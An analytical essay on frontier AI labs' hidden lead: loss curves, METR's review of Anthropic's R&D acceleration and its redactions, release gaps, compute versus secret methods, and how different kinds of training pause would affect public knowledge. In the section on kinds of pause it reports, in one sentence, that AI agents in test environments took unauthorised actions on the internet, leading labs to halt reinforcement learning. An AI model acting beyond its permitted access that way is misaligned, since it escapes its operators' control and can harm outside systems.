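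According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation well, since a company that had neglected pretraining and then caught up would show a sharper bend than one that had kept working on it. But catching up does not explain why Anthropic's curve bent at all, so some of the speed-up in 2026 probably has causes that the two companies share.

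The levels of the two curves are not comparable, because the companies used different text and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Several OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to adjust for. They are right if the companies agree on a shared text, since they could then divide the total loss by the number of characters. Until they do, outsiders cannot use the curves to tell which company is ahead in pretraining.

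The sharp bend at OpenAI also does not appear in measures of ability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changes direction in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work something out. Loss measures only the first, while benchmark scores depend on both. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mainly from better use of long answers and its recent ones mainly from better prediction, ability could have risen steadily while the loss first stayed flat and then fell.

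Earlier data support at least half of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of frontier progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and a rival who could see only the loss would have missed it.

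OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but the public benchmark indices continued on the same trend as before, so the improvement was not visible from benchmarks alone.

Pachocki wanted to use loss to set common limits, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in it as a limit:

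- It misses RL. At Anthropic, large-scale RL brought big gains in ability and almost no change in loss.
- A cap on loss would give laboratories a reason to push RL harder, although RL causes alignment problems of its own.
- Laboratories could spend the time they were waiting on finding better ways to train.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer could easily and deliberately worsen a model's measured loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have had little reason to do that. If a legal or industry limit were based on loss, they would have a reason, and their loss curves would be much weaker evidence about what they had built.

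### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest published look by an outsider at how fast a leading laboratory is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

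This was a great deal of access by industry standards. METR saw performance data for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

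Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

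Others have read the data differently. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that each company's scores on the public index sped up once, to about twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI did. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and saw a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

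If gw's account of OpenAI and nostalgebraist's suggestion are both right, OpenAI was early to RL and let pretraining slip, while Anthropic kept improving its pretraining and came to RL late. Each may have sped up mostly by learning to do what the other could already do. In that case, much of what looks like new secret knowledge is older knowledge that both companies now have. Outsiders might learn it sooner than a secret kept by only one company, since more people know it and could leave with it. This is conjecture, and METR, which saw far more of the evidence than any of these commentators, attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI.

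### What the redactions are worth as evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose the removals. According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

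Taken at face value, this means Anthropic has knowledge that other developers lack and could use. The company is in a good position to know, since its researchers compete with those developers.

The inference is still weak, because Anthropic would probably have redacted a lot anyway. Companies routinely treat figures on staff, computing power and unreleased products as confidential. Such figures could also "accelerate" a rival without revealing any method. For example, a competitor that learned how Anthropic divided its chips between pretraining and RL could immediately copy that split.

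The redactions should change an outsider's mind only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks it 80% likely that the evidence METR saw included valuable unpublished methods. Suppose also that Anthropic would redact heavily 95% of the time if the evidence included such methods, and 70% of the time, out of habit and caution, if it did not. Seeing heavy redactions then multiplies the outsider's odds by 0.95/0.70, from 4 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, which raises the probability from 80% to 84%.

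Some of the missing evidence may have been fairly harmless. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspected that the full report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic voluntarily published in December part of what it had withheld in November.

METR saw the redacted material in full, but much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. METR's aim was also to measure speed, and it reviewed scores, budgets and surveys, so an outsider might have learned little about how to train Claude even from an unredacted report.

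The risk report that Anthropic issued in August shows more clearly how a public account can differ from a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

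METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No one has shown that anything in the public version was false, but readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

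### How long models stay inside

The release gap is easier to estimate than the gap in methods, because companies sometimes disclose when a model first existed. Three well-documented cases give a range.

| Model | Known to exist inside the company | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months |
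| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began to use an early version | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 1.4 months |

The starting points differ depending on what each company disclosed, which explains part of the apparent shortening. OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it, and it changed the model before release. Most people also waited much longer than six weeks for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic at first gave it only to a few dozen organisations to use for finding security flaws. Still, competition has probably shortened the gap. OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent the winter of 2022 testing GPT-4, but a company that waited seven months today would be selling a model that several competitors had overtaken.

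The unreleased models in METR's graph of Anthropic's scores also suggest a small gap in ability. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained model. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the 29 points a year that METR's trend gives for Anthropic.

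OpenAI's internal model is the best evidence that the gap persists even just after a major release. OpenAI published the model's loss in the same month it released GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz sees a further clear step between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. The model's usefulness is unknown, and without months of RL it may still be worse than GPT-6.2 at most practical work.

For a pause beginning in early December 2026, two months is a reasonable estimate of the release gap, and anything from a few weeks to four months would be unsurprising. Open-weight models trail released closed models by six or seven months, so they would be eight or nine months behind the best models inside the laboratories. At the industry's recent pace, two months corresponds to a little over 2 points on the Epoch index, or about twice that if the laboratories' internal progress is as fast as METR believes Anthropic's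 to be.

The estimate is biased because it can include only models that companies eventually release. The table omits the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, for instance. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research could have a much larger gap than any in the table.

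## How much of the lead is secret method and how much is computing power

A leading laboratory is ahead partly because it knows things that outsiders don't, and partly because it has more chips. A pause that caps the computing power (compute) of training runs removes the advantage in chips for every model trained after it starts, but not the advantage in knowledge. A cap would therefore bring the leaders close to any outsider who can afford a run at the limit if their lead comes mostly from chips. If it comes mostly from method, they would stay well ahead, and anyone who stole their methods would gain a lot.

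### Effective compute

Researchers usually express the value of a method as a compute multiplier, which is the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for a given result. If an old method takes 30 days to reach some pretraining loss and a new one takes 10 days on the same chips, the new method has a multiplier of 3. Then

effective compute = compute used × compute multiplier

Suppose a laboratory has 10 times an outsider's compute, and its secret methods get 3 times as much from each unit of compute. Its effective compute is then 30 times the outsider's. Because the two advantages multiply, we measure their shares of the lead with logarithms. Compute accounts for log 10 / log 30, or 68%, and method for the other 32%. If a pause limits both to the outsider's compute, the lead falls to 3. If the limit is instead three times the outsider's compute, the lead falls only to 9, because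 the laboratory can use the full allowance and the outsider can't.

A lead in effective compute converts into time as follows:

lag in years = ln(lead) / ln(yearly growth factor of the outsider's effective compute)

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year. It also uses the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which was fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 14 a year.

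| What the outsider has to match | Lead | Outsider's yearly growth | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's best model, with no pause | 30 | 14 | 15 months |
| The best model the laboratory can train under the cap | 3 | 2.8 | 13 months |
| The model the laboratory trained before the pause | 30 | 2.8 | 40 months |

The cap removes nine tenths of the lead in effective compute but shortens the lag by less than three months, because it also stops the outsider from catching up by buying chips. These times assume that public methods keep improving as fast during the pause as they did before it.

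That rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues got higher estimates from their benchmark scale, though they consider these broadly consistent with earlier research. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such figures could change them by almost a factor of 10. If public methods improved tenfold a year, a factor of 3 would equal less than six months of progress.

### What 809 models show about secret methods

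The most direct attempt to separate the two advantages comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

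Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, and the model effect is whatever remains. The fitted *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%.

Dividing any of the other effects by *β* and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, so the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Developers in the last period could therefore reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than in the first. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year, not far from the 2.8 above.

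The developer effects are also large. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects explained 14%, and almost half was specific to individual models.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% using about 5,000 times as much compute. That is a difference of 2.5 on the equation's log-odds scale. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier. On a maths test,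 compute's share was about 75% in both periods.

Below the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and methods specific to one company contributed about as much to that reduction as shared progress did. This result matters more for planning a pause than the headline result does, because a low cap would force everyone to train below today's frontier.

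### Why the 80 to 90% is weaker than it looks

The figure comes from two models that different companies released more than a year apart, so it explains why the frontier rose. The developer effects are a better guide to why one company is ahead of another at a given time. They imply that OpenAI got about 4.6 times as much from its compute as DeepSeek did. If OpenAI also used ten times as much compute for some model, method would account for 40% of its lead.

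But that estimate is extremely uncertain. OpenAI's multiplier relative to small developers is about 10. Even if *β* is exactly right, the regression's standard error gives a 95% range from 0.2 to more than 500, which is too wide to tell whether OpenAI had a large stock of secret methods in early 2025 or none.

The compute figures for leading closed models are also outsiders' estimates, because the companies don't publish them. A developer effect is what remains after subtracting the contribution of compute, so if OpenAI used a third of the compute that the researchers assumed, its true multiplier is three times as large. Researchers can't detect such an error from a model's score alone, because an efficient laboratory with few chips can match the score of a wasteful one with many. The formula also counts only the compute used to pretrain and fine-tune the model itself. If a stronger model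 supplied the training text, the new model looks more efficient because the formula leaves out the stronger model's compute.

The most serious gap is that the main analysis left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The method behind these models is the one secret method of the period that outsiders know was valuable. When the researchers included the models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. On the capability measure that Ho and colleagues built, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI trained o1 with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a hundredth of what Mertens and colleagues assume for GPT-4.5. Both compute figures are speculative, and o1 uses more compute on each answer.

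The data also exclude unreleased models and anything after March 2025, so they miss most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Compute probably accounted for most of the leaders' advantage in pretraining up to early 2025. For the laboratories of December 2026, secret methods could easily account for twice as much of the lead as the study's frontier figure suggests.

### Can a follower make up for a tenfold deficit?

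Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about compute with a different argument. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab that spends so much less than the leaders could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distill the leaders' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps that lab much more than it helps the leaders.

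Scarce computing power pushes small laboratories to find efficient methods, and they can risk trying unusual ideas because a failed run costs them less. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes chips, and the leading laboratories can hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

The leaders copy too, since they read DeepSeek's papers. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. As a rough guide to how much copying helps, Epoch cites research in which a 10% rise in other firms' spending on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2 to 3%. A gain of that size is far too small to replace nine tenths of a computing budget. Distillation helps the most, since it may cut the computing needed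 several-fold.

Epoch concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold deficit in computing power, though it doesn't rule this out. DeepSeek-R1 is a partial counterexample. Epoch estimates that it used a tenth of o1's training compute, and it matched o1 in competition maths but not in every area.

All of this concerns a race in which the leaders may use as many chips as they like. A cap on training runs would remove their computing advantage in the final run. But Epoch's argument is mostly about companies' total computing budgets, most of which goes to experiments, where the leaders would keep their advantage.

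### Better methods also cost computing power

Before the final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu describe. Knowing a finished recipe can therefore save more compute than its multiplier suggests. Suppose a developer uses three units of compute on experiments for every unit in its final run. If someone gave it a recipe exactly as good as the one it would have found, it would need one unit instead of four.

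The laboratories' own research has the same two inputs, people (or AI systems) and compute, and this is the subject of the dispute about Anthropic's acceleration. METR's tentative 80% for AI left out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up this possibility with a model borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

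software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times as much compute to test their ideas. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, and labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to extra R&D compute.

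In the model, research is also much harder to speed up without more chips. Doubling progress takes twice the labour if compute doubles as well, but 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)) if compute stays fixed. METR (2026) gave the same figure as a guess in a July note.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives larger numbers. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment. She reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. (This follows if methods had supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress.) Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so she squares this to get a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to perhaps 10, because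 ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Her calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. If Anthropic increased it in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, the first estimate would be 2 to 3 times instead of 4 to 9 times.

Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, but the argument needs evidence that the increase happened. METR's reasons for crediting AI might answer the objection, but Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and a series of these snapshots would let outsiders check whether the increase happened. The two sides may also be answering different questions. Anthropic would have had less reason to buy more experiments if AI had not made its researchers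 faster, so someone who asks what would happen without AI assistance should attribute some of the extra compute to AI.

Tadepalli's split is useful for a pause because regulators can count chips. If rules capped only the size of single training runs, the leaders could still run many more small experiments than anyone else, and their multiplier of 3 could grow to 4 or 5 during the pause. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict R&D compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such rules from companies' logs. In its example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%.

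With Tadepalli's exponents, even such a severe cut in research compute would leave the leaders' methods improving at 58% of their former rate, or (20/66)^0.45, if labour stayed the same and experiments shrank in proportion.

### Methods whose value depends on scale

The discussion so far has treated a multiplier as a fixed number, but many methods, such as the transformer, save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of these methods, which seemed to improve every year because developers kept using them in larger runs. Better data may account for much of the rest.

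Two invented methods show what this means for a cap.

| Compute of the training run | Multiplier of method A | Multiplier of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 1 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 4 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 16 | 2.5 |

A laboratory that trains at 10²⁶ operations would guard method A closely and might not bother to hide method B. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the two methods are about equally useful. Under a cap of 10²², method A is useless, and method B would put anyone who had it ten times ahead of anyone without it.

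There are reasons to expect some of each kind. Khatri and colleagues found RL methods that did better in small runs and worse in large ones. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that companies specialising in small models use compute more efficiently. They suggest this may be partly because experiments at that scale are easier to repeat. If so, a low cap would favour universities and small companies, which can do many runs at the permitted size and have had years of practice at it. The leading laboratories would have to find out which of their secret methods still helped at that size.

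Scale-dependent methods also make it harder to separate method from compute in the study. Its equation uses the same *β* for every developer. If OpenAI's methods gained more from each tenfold increase in compute than its rivals' methods did, part of that advantage would appear in the results as an effect of compute.

### Are cheap models catching up with expensive ones?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on a small fixed budget, which they call "meek", will eventually come close to the best. They start from a scaling law for pretraining loss:

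*L* = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss can't fall below 1.7 however large *C*, the effective compute, becomes. A developer who spends $1,000 on every model still benefits each year from cheaper chips (a factor of 1.4) and better algorithms (2.8), while the leaders also increase their spending 3.6-fold each year. With these numbers, the gap in loss widens for 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, because the leaders gain less and less as their loss approaches 1.7. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

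This argument assumes that everyone gets the better algorithms. If the leaders kept all of them secret and the small developer gained only from cheaper chips, the same equations would give a peak gap 2.7 times as large, at 5.8 years. The models would still converge eventually, but it would take a long time.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models on sale had moved remarkably close to the best, but their data on training were inconclusive and, if anything, suggested a constant or growing gap. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This is good evidence that old abilities quickly become cheap for customers, but much weaker evidence about public knowledge, because a customer can buy a cheap answer from a closed model without learning how the company built the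 model.

A year after the "meek" argument, some of the same researchers showed how much it depends on the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scores of cheap and expensive models always converge if the measure has an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions the scores converge only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. Hardly anything of interest grows that slowly. In base 10, log log *C* goes from 1.38 to 1.43 while compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

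A model that gets 99.5% of a test right makes half as many mistakes as one that gets 99% right. Under the scaling law Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. The difference is negligible for a chatbot answering routine questions, but it could matter a great deal for an agent working through thousands of steps, where one mistake can ruin the job.

Ability on a scale like the Epoch index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a steady threefold advantage in method would always add the same number of points. If no pause comes, the gap on such a scale is more likely to widen than to close in the next two or three years. Epoch AI expects the American companies' new data centres and US export controls to increase the difference in compute, and the leaders can also use more of the best AI in their own research.

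## Whether a pause fixes the public record below the real frontier

A pause can look like a freeze on public knowledge, because outsiders learn mostly from the models and papers that developers put out. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the day a pause begins, the leading laboratories hold useful methods that are not public.
2. The public record improves through model releases, papers, and large training runs in which outsiders replicate what the leaders have done.
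3. A pause stops all of these.
4. Nothing else takes their place.
5. What is already public stays public.

So the public floor stays where it was, below what insiders know.

Scher (2026) comes close to this argument in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He writes that if the groups capable of frontier research neither publish nor leak their methods, other people will know only what they can learn from open-source work, which may be several months behind the frontier. He adds that this would delay secret projects at first but would give no lasting assurance that they had not advanced.

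The evidence about withheld research is good enough to accept that the laboratories hold useful secrets. The argument's weakest premise is that a pause stops releases, papers and replications. Company pauses so far have not stopped them, and only one of the kinds of pause discussed below would.

### What each kind of pause would stop

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November, though no incident prompted that delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over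 safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment.

The public record kept growing throughout the pause. DeepSeek published its report on V4.1-Flash in September, the fully open Instella-MoE came out the same month, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro soon afterwards. A company that pauses alone can't control what its rivals publish. Anthropic had also kept its frontier training methods secret, so the public lost very little when it paused.

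A pause by one country would do more, but the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and a US pause would leave them free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US-only pause. The paper presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that campaigns for a halt.

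The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, thinks a US slowdown would slow China too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American algorithms to steal. This is plausible for the developers that rely most on distillation. It would slow the growth of public knowledge without stopping it.

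A pause that only caps training at the leader's level would hold the frontier in place but could let the public record move closer to it. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under that rule, every company behind OpenAI could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level, and could have published how it got there.

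A cap well below the frontier would stop the large replication runs. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, and its drafters estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. But a cap on compute would leave research legal. Scher (2025) said in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that if governments banned only large training runs or only research, progress would continue through the other. The draft assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train when a pause begins could be trained under the cap about 15 months later, and anyone could publish the methods that made this possible.

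### Bans on research and publication

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well. Its Article VIII covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. It also covers decentralised training and the design of better AI chips, but exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

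Under the draft, an international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and forbid prohibited research. They would also have to not share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it.

A second version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. Its *Article VIII* omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically" and restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or efficiency. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

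Those two adverbs could decide whether public knowledge keeps advancing during a pause. A threefold gain in a year can consist of about 23 separate improvements of 5% each, none of which anyone would call dramatic. Most of the fixes that raised DAPO's score on a maths test from 30% to 50% were small in this way. Under MIRI's narrower wording, a researcher could argue that each fix was legal by itself, unless the technical body tightened the definition. The broader wording would cover them all.

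Neither version clearly settles whether a lab may publish secrets from before the pause. Suppose OpenAI found a method in 2025, when the research was legal, and wants to publish it two years into a pause. Publishing it might count as sharing prohibited research, but a lawyer could argue the opposite. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check or support a research ban lists keeping existing algorithms and data secret as a separate measure. A treaty meant to keep public knowledge at its pre-pause level would need to ban publishing such methods explicitly.

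American courts might also strike down a ban on publication. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether this automatic secrecy violates freedom of speech.

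If such a ban survived, it could be very effective against open research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth of progress at the former pace would take 10 to 100 years. Secret research is harder to suppress, and in his 2025 talk Scher described checking compliance with a research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

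Other people who want a slowdown would instead make publication compulsory. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is an arms-control deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that he wants laboratories to "publish everything about how they train AI models". The post *total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would let people learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. Under Plan A, the gap between public knowledge and the laboratories' secret methods would shrink sharply soon after the deal began.

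| Kind of pause | Example | Effect on the public floor |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Anthropic's delay of November 2026 | Rises about as fast as before |
| One country stops | A pause in the United States alone | Rises, probably more slowly |
| Cap at the leader's level | The open letter of March 2023 | Rises towards the cap |
| Low compute cap, research still legal | A limit of 10²⁴ operations and nothing else | Rises through better methods, without large replications |
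| Low compute cap, with research and publication banned | MIRI's draft | Nearly fixed, apart from leaks and secret work |
| Slower development with compulsory publication | Plan A | Jumps towards the closed frontier |

MIRI's drafters say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The proposals with more support mostly do not restrict publication. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement now signed by 1,386 laboratory employees, does not mention it. Lotz and Ortutay's report on the essays that Amodei and Altman published on 30 November lists measures on testing, safety standards and limits on model capabilities, but none on publication.

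### How secrets could get out during a strict pause

Even if governments adopted a low cap and banned publication, the public record would stay fixed only if no other route replaced papers and releases.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and people in the field commonly believe that a few hundred of them are critical. These people change jobs often. Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Shengjia Zhao, who all signed the employees' statement, left OpenAI for other companies. California law generally prevents employers from stopping such moves, although departing staff must still keep trade secrets. A long pause would push more people out, because a company that may not train frontier models needs fewer people who know how to train them.

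MIRI's draft would have governments track where former researchers work. The proposal is modelled on a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. So far, though, most job moves have carried knowledge from one closed company to another. More people then know the secret, but the public record grows only when someone publishes it.

Both weights and methods have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. That July SemiAnalysis published what it said were the architecture, training data and costs of GPT-4, four months after OpenAI declined to disclose them. OpenAI has never confirmed the details.

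Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 with a clipping limit ε of 10 instead of the usual 0.2, and a person could pass on that whole secret in one text message. A collection of thousands of training environments is much harder to leak by accident, though a thief with access to the right server could still copy it.

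**Theft.** Scher doubts that company security would stand up to a well-resourced state. But a state that stole a training method would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so theft would enable more governments to cheat but would not necessarily add anything to the public record.

Companies publish some methods once secrecy is no longer worth much. Google DeepMind reportedly holds strategic papers for six months, and DeepSeek waited more than eight months before describing one of its fixes for unstable training. A pause changes how much secrecy is worth, because a company cannot earn money from a method for training models it is not allowed to train.

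Suppose a laboratory has a method that would be worth $100 million if training resumed now, but its value falls by 40% with each year of pause, as hardware changes and other people work the method out. Publishing it now would bring $10 million in reputation and recruits. If the laboratory expects a one-year pause, secrecy is worth $60 million, so it keeps the method secret. If it expects a five-year pause, secrecy is worth about $8 million, so it publishes if the law allows. Commercial secrecy is therefore a reasonable safeguard only in a short pause.

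### Rediscovery by small teams and AI agents

Outsiders could also rediscover the laboratories' methods. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, eight H100s perform that many operations in a day and a half, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. The draft would move clusters of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, so this kind of research would fall below the threshold.

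The result may make secrets look easier to rediscover than they are, because it concerns methods that Meta and DeepSeek chose to describe. Fewer outsiders can repeat experiments that need more chips, so methods found through very large experiments may stay secret longer. A team with eight chips might also try a method that helps only in large runs, see almost no benefit, and drop it.

AI agents running on open-weight models could do an increasing share of the work in these experiments. Scher notes that AI systems that do research are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Their usefulness depends on how well they do the work.

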